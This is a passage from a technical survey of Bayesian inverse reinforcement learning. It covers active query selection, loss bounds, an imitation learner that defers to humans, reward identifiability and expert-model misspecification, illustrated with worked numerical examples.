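*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced the idea of letting the observer choose the states in which the expert demonstrates an action. Its rule measures how much the posterior samples disagree about the expert's policy. Each sampled reward function gives an action a probability between 0 and 1. For each action, the observer divides this range into equal intervals, finds the share of samples in each interval and computes the entropy of these shares. A state's score is the average entropy over its actions, and the observer asks for a demonstration in the state with the highest score. The doors score zero because every sample gives each door a probability of 1/3.

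Bajgar and colleagues object that this rule can waste questions on states where the best action is already known. In their example, the first state has one action worth either 5 or 7 and another worth 1. In the second state, each of two actions is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, so the better one is unknown. With β = 2, they calculate a higher score for the first state. But they treat the two possible probabilities of the expert choosing the best action there, 0.9997 and 0.999994, as different, while the original rule puts them in the same interval unless there are nearly 3,000 intervals. With ten intervals, the observer correctly asks in the second state. The objection does apply to a less reliable expert. With β = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.69 and 0.77, which fall in different intervals, so the observer asks in the first state, where there is nothing useful to learn.

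Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by considering only which action is best under each reward function. For each action in a state, they add up the posterior probabilities of the reward functions that make it optimal and subtract those of the rest. The observer compares the highest total in each state and asks in the state where it is smallest. As in twenty questions, a good question splits the remaining reward functions into groups of similar total probability.

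Under certain conditions, the number of questions needed to identify the right hypothesis grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For 500 hypotheses and an expert who is right nine times in ten, the bound is at best about 92 questions for 95 per cent confidence, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds about seven. The conditions exclude a prior that allows every possible policy, because an action in one state then gives no information about any other state and the observer has to ask about all of them.

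In simulations with 500 candidate reward functions, the method needed far fewer questions than the bound. It identified the correct reward function after about 10 questions in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a maze with only 900 states. Melo and Lopes suggest the maze was harder because its only reward was at the exit. Many of the equally sparse alternative reward functions may have led to the same policy in large parts of the maze.

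None of these rules accounts for how much return a mistake would lose. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rule that does, called ActiveVaR. The observer takes the policy that is optimal for the MAP reward and computes how much return that policy would lose from each starting state under every posterior sample. The 95th percentile of these losses is the state's value at risk (VaR), and the observer asks in the state with the highest VaR. The observer stops asking when the highest VaR falls below a chosen limit, for instance 5 per cent of the optimal return.

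The table applies the rules to three places. At the second junction, one path is better by 10 under H2, the other is better by 10 under H3, and the two are equally good under H1. The spread of action probabilities uses ten intervals.

| Measure | First junction | Second junction | Identical doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction (nats) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Spread of action probabilities (nats) | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0 |
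| Total for the leading action (lowest is best) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 95th percentile of the loss | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Information about the reward (nats) | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0 |

The rule of Lopes and colleagues favours the second junction because the three hypotheses give three different probabilities there. But a single action is less informative there than at the first junction, because a person who is indifferent under H1 still has to take one of the paths, and the observer may mistake indifference for a preference. After seeing the person go Right at the first junction, the observer would learn most by asking at the second, where the information rises to 0.69 nats.

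In one experiment, on a grid with a barrier and few informative states, an observer who asked in random states needed 3.45 times more demonstrations than one using ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. ActiveVaR's advantage was much smaller in grids where almost any question was informative. ActiveVaR can also choose a trajectory for the robot to perform, after which a person marks the good and bad parts. An earlier method that chose trajectories by information gain learned more from each one, but it took 866 seconds to choose, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

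The loss from a starting state includes mistakes the policy would make later, so ActiveVaR can query the wrong state. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two choices in a row. The first is between rewards of 2 and −2 and the second between 10 and −10, and the observer does not know which action gives which reward. With γ = 0.9, an apprentice who starts at the first choice can lose up to 22, and one who starts at the second can lose up to 20, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the apprentice is equally likely to start at either choice, its expected loss is 10.5. Learning the right action at the first choice reduces the expected loss to 9.5, while learning the right action at the second reduces it to 1.

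### Asking until the apprentice is reliable

An apprentice can choose the better of two actions without estimating how much better it is. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also propose PAC-EIG, a rule for gathering only the information the apprentice needs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that a policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

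For each state, the observer compares the apprentice's action with every alternative. The action is correct if it is at least as good, approximately correct if it loses less than ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. A policy that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at each step loses less than ε in total. These labels depend on the unknown reward, so the observer requests the demonstration that would give the most information about them. While it is still learning, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, which is the optimal-action version of Šošić and colleagues' MAP policy.

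At the first junction, this apprentice goes Right, which is correct under H2 and H3 but incorrect under H1. A question there gives 0.64 nats of information about the label and the same amount about the reward. If the apprentice should always act the same way under H2 and H3, PAC-EIG would not select questions to distinguish them, whereas a rule based on information about the reward would.

This is the first rule with a guarantee for an expert who makes mistakes and an apprentice who must be reliable in this sense. As long as no policy meets the standard, the apprentice's action in some state has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being incorrect. That action also has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being the best, because the apprentice chose the most probable candidate. The expert would behave differently in these two cases, so watching the expert in that state gives at least some minimum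 amount of information. The observer's initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must end.

The resulting bound on the number of questions is very loose, at about 1.5 trillion for 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In an experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with the same β, ε and δ, the apprentice met the standard within 50 questions and no longer lost any reward. This result came from a variant that gives more weight to states the apprentice visits often. The plain version, to which the theorem applies, did only about as well as ActiveVaR. The grid had two starting states, so much of it did not matter to the apprentice. On an 8 × 8 grid where the apprentice could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new rules.

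All these rules need a posterior that responds to new demonstrations. In their August 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues tested this on random grids by requesting up to 30 five-step demonstrations, chosen for how much information they were expected to give about the reward. QVIRL learned almost as well as the slow sampler ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests, probably because its uncertainty estimates did not change enough to guide new requests. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL began with one trajectory and then chose each starting point from 100 candidates. It learned much faster with either information gain or ActiveVaR than with random requests. This extends active learning with a full posterior to continuous states, although the only comparison was with random requests.

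### Acting when no one can answer

If the apprentice cannot ask, it can estimate how badly a policy might do. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) compute the policy's loss under each posterior sample and sort the losses. With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st smallest loss is an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the loss, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is slightly above the 950th smallest loss to allow for chance variation in the samples. Samples from a random walk are correlated, so the real confidence is lower unless the observer runs the sampler for longer.

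Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids, scaling the reward weights so that their absolute values summed to one. After a single demonstration, the average bound was 0.94, and the true loss was below the bound in 98 per cent of cases. An older bound, which does not use a posterior, gave 142.59. This was uninformative, because no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. The older bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

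The bounds can also help a user choose between policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum compared a policy that drove safely, one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. After one demonstration of safe driving, the bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which correctly ranked the policies from safest to most dangerous. A worst-case bound that ignored the probability of each reward function ranked the safe policy last. That bound depended mainly on how closely each policy matched the demonstrator's time in each lane, and the safe policy kept to the right while the demonstrator changed lanes.

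Computing a bound does not change what the apprentice does, so no reward is lost unless the user rejects a policy that would have done well. Making the policy more cautious does reduce expected reward. When Middle is worth 5 at the junction instead of 7, an apprentice that maximises the average over the worst tenth of cases gives up 1 point of expected value by going Middle rather than Right.

On the 8 × 8 grids, this kind of caution reduced expected return nearly four times as much with QVIRL's posterior as with ValueWalk's, and it improved return less in the worst tenth. The loss in expected return therefore depends on how well the method represents the tails of the posterior.

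Brown and Niekum instead reduced the 99th percentile of the loss directly, changing the policy's action in one state at a time. In one example, a single demonstration had shown that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. Under the most likely reward function they were only slightly worse, but the cautious policy avoided them in case they were much worse. A percentile can still miss rare disasters. If a policy loses nothing in 99.5 per cent of cases and everything in the rest, the 99th percentile of its loss is zero, whereas the average loss over the worst tenth of cases would include the disaster.

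### Deferring to the human

Bajgar and colleagues connect this work to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Both of their papers cite three principles from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019): a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should initially be uncertain about them, and it should ultimately learn about them from human behaviour. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can put these principles into practice, since the prior represents the initial uncertainty and the demonstrations provide the behaviour. Choosing questions well matters because human time is scarce, and the dangerous situations in which a machine most needs guidance may rarely occur in ordinary recordings.

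*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a machine that can hand over to a human at any moment. Its hypotheses are models of how the human acts, and a reward function combined with an expert model gives one such model. The machine ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The probability that the machine takes a given action is the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to that action. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the machine lets the human choose with the remaining probability.

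With α = 0.01, the machine keeps all three models at the junction. The lowest probabilities they give are 0.00004 for Left, 0.00004 for Right and 0.047 for Middle. These add up to about 0.047, so the machine defers to the person the remaining 95 per cent of the time. At the three identical doors, every model gives each door 1/3, so the lowest probabilities add up to one. The machine then chooses a door itself, even though the person is unpredictable, because the models agree.

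In a simulated example, the machine recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each client wants four features, such as vegetarian food, each at a particular frequency. This gives 531,441 possible models of the human agent. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly do not match these frequencies. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, the machine asked the human about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

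Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the machine asks the human tends to zero, and that events that would have been very unlikely with the human in charge remain unlikely with the machine. This matters most where the machine cannot start again after a mistake. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that it could. The new guarantees require the true model of the human to be among the hypotheses and α to be well below its prior probability.

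The machine stops being cautious once the posterior concentrates on one hypothesis, whether or not the evidence justifies it. After seeing the person go Left once, the machine gives H2 and H3 a probability of about 0.00003 each. With α = 0.01, it drops them and stops asking at the junction. But suppose people who prefer Right actually go Left by mistake one time in twenty. The correct probability that this person prefers Right is then about 7 per cent, but the machine no longer considers that possibility. The rules for choosing questions have the same weakness, because when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, the expected information from every question is close to zero, even if that hypothesis is false.

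Brown and Niekum's loss bounds failed in this way when β, the assumed reliability of the expert, was set too high. Their simulated expert chose its actions at random 20 per cent of the time. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate. With β = 50, they were tighter but often lower than the true loss, so a robot that asked for help only when its bound was high would have stopped asking too soon.

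A lower α keeps improbable models under consideration for longer, so the machine asks more questions. With α = 0.00001, the machine at the junction would keep deferring until it had seen the person go Left twice. But no value of α helps if the hypotheses don't include the true model. Cohen and colleagues name this as one of the main weaknesses of their results.

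## When the rewards cannot be told apart or the expert model is wrong

Two problems remain even if the observer computes the average exactly. Some reward functions predict the same behaviour, so no demonstration can distinguish them and their relative weights depend only on the prior. The expert model may also be wrong, and the posterior can then concentrate on a wrong reward function.

### Reward functions that predict the same behaviour

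Suppose the observer has watched a Boltzmann-rational expert for so long that it knows every action probability. From these it can work out how much worse each action is than the best action in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = ln [p(a | s) / the largest p(b | s)] / β.

But the probabilities contain no information about V(s), the value of the state itself. The observer can pick any numbers for V, and the reward function

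R(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ × (the average of V over the next states)

will produce exactly the behaviour it saw. Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an expert who also values being unpredictable, and they explain it by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves one free number per state.

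Moving from one of these reward functions to another is called potential shaping. It gives every state a number Φ, the potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. In the three-cell corridor, let Φ be 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The person now gets an extra 0.9 for entering the middle cell and loses 1 for each press there. The two Q-values in the middle cell fall from 9 and 7.29 to 8 and 6.29, but they still differ by 1.71, so the person presses each button as often as before.

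In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe a second family of indistinguishable rewards, which arises when the reward depends on where a step ends. On a slippery floor where a press works eight times in ten, a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for slipping averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0.5 for moving and 2 for slipping. Only the average enters the Q-value, so an observer can't tell these rewards apart. Skalse and colleagues prove that the two families are the only ambiguity left once the observer knows a Boltzmann-rational expert's whole policy. An observer who sees only trajectories also learns nothing about the rewards for unreachable steps.

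An expert who never makes mistakes reveals less about the rewards than one who sometimes does. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a perfect expert's policy shows which action is best but not by how much. The policy therefore can't be used to distinguish between reward functions that have the same best actions.

None of this harms predictions in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If R1 and R2 give every action the same probability, their likelihoods are equal and

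p(R1 | D) / p(R2 | D) = p(R1) / p(R2)

for any demonstrations D. The observer never learns which is right, but it doesn't need to, because the averaged prediction is the same for any split of the probability between them. The two also share their optimal policies, so an apprentice in that environment loses nothing either.

### The door and the room

Rewards that cannot be told apart can cause prediction errors when the environment changes. Suppose a person in a corridor can walk to a door that opens onto a room, where the trip ends. Nobody can stop in the doorway, and there is no other way into the room. One hypothesis gives the person a reward of 1 at the door, and the other gives a reward of 1/0.9 (about 1.11) in the room, one step later. With γ = 0.9, the second reward is worth 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1 at the door, so every action in the corridor has the same Q-value under both hypotheses. If the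 observer starts with probabilities of 0.7 for the door and 0.3 for the room, watching a thousand trips does not change them.

Now a builder moves the room to the other end of the corridor, and the door opens onto a cupboard. If the person always takes the better way, the predicted probabilities are 0.7 for walking to the door and 0.3 for walking to the room, which come straight from the prior. If the person takes the better way 95 per cent of the time, they become 0.68 and 0.32.

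The averaged prediction is now only as good as the prior. A second observer who began with equal probabilities would predict 0.5 and 0.5 after the same thousand trips, and no test in the old building could show which observer to trust. The simplest way to check for this problem is to repeat the calculation with a different prior and compare the predictions for the new environment. If they differ despite plentiful demonstrations, the prior determines the prediction.

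The two hypotheses are related by potential shaping, with a potential of −1.11 in the room, but only on the steps that the old building allowed. Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, but this guarantee requires shaping the reward for every possible step. Full shaping would also subtract 1 from the reward for entering the room from the corridor, a step that used to be impossible. The room hypothesis has no such penalty.

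Skalse and colleagues show that inferred rewards can transfer very badly when rewards may depend on where a step ends. On the slippery floor, a reward of x for moving and 4 − 4x for slipping averages 0.8 whatever x is. The reward for moving could be −10 if slipping paid 44. Once the floor is dry and every press works, only x matters, and x could be any number given the demonstrations. Their theorem states this for any state and action whose transition probabilities change. It does not apply if the observer knows that rewards depend only on the state and the action, so this assumption can decide whether the inferred rewards are useful in a new environment.

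### Demonstrations in more than one environment

If the person walks to the room on a single trip in the rebuilt corridor, the probability of the room hypothesis rises from 0.3 to 0.89. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their kind of expert. If two experts share a reward function but act in sufficiently different environments, or have different discount factors, their policies together determine the rewards up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true rewards into the same new reward function.

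Observing a second person with a different discount factor can show whether the reward is at the door or in the room, without changing the building. For a less patient person with γ = 0.5, the value at the door is 1 under the first hypothesis but only 0.5 × 1.11 = 0.56 under the second. If this person is offered an alternative worth 0.8 at the moment they would reach the door, they will tend to refuse it if they care about the door and accept it if they care about the room. However, the observer has to know both discount factors and be sure that both people want the same thing. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards.

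Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose where the expert demonstrates. Their main illustration is a maze with three goal squares and patches of lava. The expert walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze never reveal the other two. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the current posterior.
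2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest expected loss under those samples.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest loss is largest.
4. Update the posterior, using each demonstration's own transition probabilities to compute its Q-values.

In the old building, walking to the door satisfies both hypotheses, so the expected loss is zero and the observer has no reason to ask. In the new one, if the right destination is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the best policy still loses 0.3 on average, so the observer asks there. Three demonstrations in three mazes were enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava. Once the largest expected loss is zero, the mean-reward policy is optimal in every environment on the list. This guarantee does not cover other environments, and someone has to build or find the listed ones.

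Asking the person to compare short pieces of behaviour may also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough of these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, if the person's mistakes are Boltzmann-distributed. In the old building, the observer could ask whether the person would prefer just the step through the doorway or just the moment in the room.

### Averaging over all compatible rewards

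An apprentice in a new environment has to choose a policy even if no further demonstrations are available. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes planning with the centroid, the unweighted average of all the compatible reward functions within certain bounds. Like the mean-reward policy, the resulting policy has the lowest average loss over those reward functions.

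The centroid has a simple formula. For a Boltzmann-rational expert it is, up to rescaling,

R(s, a) = ln [p(a | s) / the largest p(b | s)].

This is β times A(s, a). The bounds on V are symmetric around zero in every state, so the unknown values average to zero, leaving only the part that the expert's behaviour reveals. The observer can estimate the centroid from action frequencies, without planning or sampling.

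A posterior mean is also an average over reward functions, but its prior expresses what the observer believes about the expert. Lazzati and Metelli choose their prior to treat all policies equally, and do not assume that the expert's reward function came from it. A uniform prior over rewards does not treat all policies equally. Suppose one path leads to a single room and another to a choice of two rooms, and the three rooms have independent rewards from the same uniform distribution. Ignoring discounting, the second path is best with probability 2/3 because it offers two chances of a good room. Lazzati and Metelli's prior would make all four policies, two of which take each path, equally probable, so each path would have a probability of 1/2.

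Whether the uniform prior is biased depends on what the observer knows. If the rooms are alike, 2/3 is the right answer. The alternative prior also changes with the building's layout, which would be strange for a belief about what someone wants.

The corridor with swapped buttons shows a more practical weakness of the centroid. With β = 1, the centroid gives a reward of 0 for pressing right in every cell, and rewards of −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 for pressing left in the left, middle and right cells. After the swap, the right-hand button moves the person left, but pressing it still has a reward of 0. An apprentice that plans with the centroid therefore keeps pressing it and ends up at the wrong wall, as behavioural cloning does.

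Lazzati and Metelli saw this tendency in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow actions reversed direction. Their policies replayed the demonstrated actions as far as possible. An observer whose prior attaches rewards only to cells would have the apprentice press the opposite arrows to reach the same cells. The centroid averages over rewards for reaching the right-hand cell and rewards for pressing the right-hand button, which the demonstrations do not distinguish.

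*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a least-squares rule to pick a different representative reward function and studies how many demonstrations are needed to estimate it. An apprentice can plan with a representative reward function, but the observer can't use it to decide how to weight the door against the room in a forecast.

### Rational and anti-rational experts

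So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and ask whether an observer who knows the policy perfectly can work out both the planner and the reward function.

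Under H1 at the junction, Left, Right and Middle are worth 10, 0 and 7, and the person goes Left with probability 0.953. An anti-rational person, who tries to get as little reward as possible, would choose all three actions with the same probabilities if they were worth −10, 0 and −7. An observer who believes the person is anti-rational and has these negated rewards therefore predicts the probability of every action correctly. But an apprentice that tries to maximize the negated rewards will go Right, and if the person is in fact rational, it earns 0 instead of 10.

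Reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged in every environment. Demonstrations in other environments therefore cannot distinguish the two versions, and confusing them cannot make forecasts of the expert's actions worse. The difference matters only to someone who wants to serve the expert's goals. If the observer gives probability w to the rational version, with rewards R, and 1 − w to the anti-rational version, with rewards −R, the mean reward is wR − (1 − w)R = (2w − 1)R. The mean-reward policy is therefore correct for any w above one half, but demonstrations cannot change w.

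This pair is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has three steps.

1. Any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The planner might, for example, ignore the rewards and always produce that policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour says nothing about rewards. Whatever the apprentice then does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the largest loss possible.
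2. Preferring simple explanations does not fix this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and a few extra instructions turn the policy into a bad explanation, such as a person who acts by rote and wants nothing. The bad explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, and reversing all the signs adds almost nothing to the length.
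3. The explanation that people would accept as reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They acknowledge that the third step is a conjecture. The second depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol. They answer that in any ordinary language, the operations needed to build the bad explanations are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because acting by rote takes no longer than following the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards does not help either.

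A stronger objection is that people do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. An observer might also examine the algorithm the expert follows. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game either because she wants to win money or because she wants to lose to Bob to please him. If her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confidence suggests he has the better hand, she wants him to win. But the observer still has to know what the parts of the algorithm stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled code.

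The result makes explicit what Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already assumes, more than it refutes the method. The Boltzmann model with a positive β excludes the anti-rational person and the person who acts by rote. Excluding the anti-rational person is entirely a matter of judgement, but we can partly test whether someone acts by rote, because such a person would keep pressing the right-hand button after the swap.

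### Growing confident in the least bad hypothesis

In practice, an expert model's errors are usually less extreme. Each demonstration still multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, even if neither hypothesis is true. Over many demonstrations, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest average log loss, even if that loss is high.

Suppose a person goes left 60 per cent of the time, and an observer starts with two equally probable hypotheses, one that the probability of going left is 0.9 and the other that it is 0.2. The average log loss is 0.98 nats per trip under the first and 1.05 under the second. The difference is only 0.07 nats per trip, but after 100 trips, 60 of them to the left, the first hypothesis is about 1,170 times as probable as the second.

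| Observer | Predicted probability of Left | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trips | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| After 100 trips | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Uniform guess | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Learning has made the observer's predictions worse than guessing. Averaging over the hypotheses limited the observer's losses while they disagreed, but this benefit disappeared as the posterior narrowed. A test does reveal the failure, because the observer expects a loss of 0.33 nats per trip and its actual loss is three times as large.

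Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, saw a milder version of this. They simulated demonstrations of 20 related tasks with different reward functions. A sampler that assumed one reward function for all the tasks slowly got worse as it received more demonstrations, while one that let the reward function vary between tasks improved.

A wrong expert model can cause larger errors in the inferred rewards than in the predictions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study an observer who assumes one expert model and watches an expert who follows another. By their main criterion, the assumed model is robust if the observer always infers a reward function within a distance ε of the true one. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies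 the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the expert model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

For example, if a person choosing between two actions takes the first with probability 0.501, the Boltzmann model implies that they prefer it. At 0.499, the model implies that they prefer the second, and reversed rewards are at distance 1. A slight habit that the model leaves out could shift the probability from one value to the other.

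The distance does not measure how strong the preference is, so this example overstates the practical harm if the observer knows β and can see that the person is almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate also assume that the observer knows the whole policy. With only a hundred demonstrations, the posterior would be split between the two preferences, and the average would stay close to one half.

The observer may also be wrong about which options the person had. Someone who takes the bus because the train is cancelled will seem to dislike trains to an observer who thinks the train was running. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic.

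### Averaging over expert models as well

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to reduce such errors: adding detail to the expert model by hand, and learning the model from data. A Bayesian observer can combine them by treating the expert model m as a second unknown and averaging over it too:

p(a | s, D) = Σ p(a | s, R, m) × p(R, m | D),

where the sum runs over all pairs of R and m. Each addition makes room for behaviour that the simple model could not explain, but also gives the wrong rewards new ways to fit.

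The simplest addition is to treat β as unknown. In the example above, reducing β to about 18 per cent of its assumed value lowers the first hypothesis's prediction from 0.9 to 0.6, the correct value. But the observer may then be unable to tell an unreliable person from an indifferent one. Someone who presses buttons at random may have β = 0 and any preferences, or a high β and no preferences.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf infer β together with the rewards, as in their earlier work, but their prior requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, so that a larger β cannot be mistaken for larger rewards. They also find the Boltzmann formula hard to justify, and offer an alternative in which the observer specifies only how far from optimal the expert is likely to be. The observer infers a posterior over policies from the demonstrations, then gives more weight to reward functions under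 which those policies are closer to optimal. Because the rewards are inferred from the policies, they cannot help to predict what the expert will do in unvisited states of the same environment, and that prediction depends on the prior over policies.

The expert may also be mistaken about the environment. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers the expert's beliefs about the transition probabilities together with the rewards. Suppose a person turns down a guaranteed reward of 3 for a gamble that pays off one time in five. They may value the prize at 20 and know the odds, or value it at 10 and believe the gamble pays off two times in five. Either way, the gamble is worth 4 to them, so they make the same choices. Once they learn the true odds, they keep gambling if they value the prize at 20 but tend to stop if they value it at 10.

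The paper handles this with a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded outcomes are probable. A coefficient λ sets the prior's strength. If 20 of 100 recorded gambles succeeded, the false belief is about 9,400 times less probable than the true one at λ = 1, but only 2.5 times less probable at λ = 0.1. The observer's choice of λ largely determines whether the person looks greedy or misinformed. With a large λ, the fitted beliefs also become pessimistic about situations outside the data. This pessimism made the learned policies more robust in simulated robot tasks, but it is not evidence that the expert is pessimistic.

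Some people demonstrate in order to teach. In the model from *Showing versus Doing*, a teacher with reward function R chooses a trajectory j with probability proportional to p(R | j)^α, where p(R | j) is the posterior of a learner who assumes the teacher is simply doing the task. Suppose two routes lead to the teacher's goal, and someone simply going there would take each half the time. One route fits only that goal, while the other fits a second goal equally well. With α = 1, the teacher takes the unambiguous route two-thirds of the time.

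In an experiment with 59 people, those asked to show a partner where the reward was took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who just collected the reward. In a second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or lost people points. People who were demonstrating made detours over safe tiles and even walked in loops on them. A standard algorithm learned the rewards better from these people than from those just doing the task, even though it assumed that the demonstrators were just doing the task too.

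That may not always happen, because an observer could take a loop on a safe tile as a sign that the tile is rewarding in itself. The observer also has to work out whether the person is teaching. Even a good model of how the person teaches is not enough to predict their actions, because they will probably skip the detours when nobody is watching.

Finally, demonstrations may come from several people, none of them very good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require an upper limit on how much reward each person loses compared with the best policy, instead of fitting a β for each person. They keep every reward function consistent with all the limits, so each new person can only shrink this set. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can come close to the reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody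 demonstrates anything near that policy. They also construct cases in which a method that sets a separate β for each person from the same limits keeps a fixed error, while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

The set contains no probabilities, so an observer who wants a forecast must add a prior over its members. The method also depends on correct limits. At the junction, someone who always goes Middle loses 3 under every hypothesis. If the observer believes that this person loses at most 2, no hypothesis remains, and the observer knows that something is wrong. A posterior would not reveal the problem, because its probabilities add up to one however badly every hypothesis fits. But a wrong limit can also go unnoticed. If a person who prefers Right always goes Left out of habit, and the observer believes that they lose at most 5, only H1 remains.
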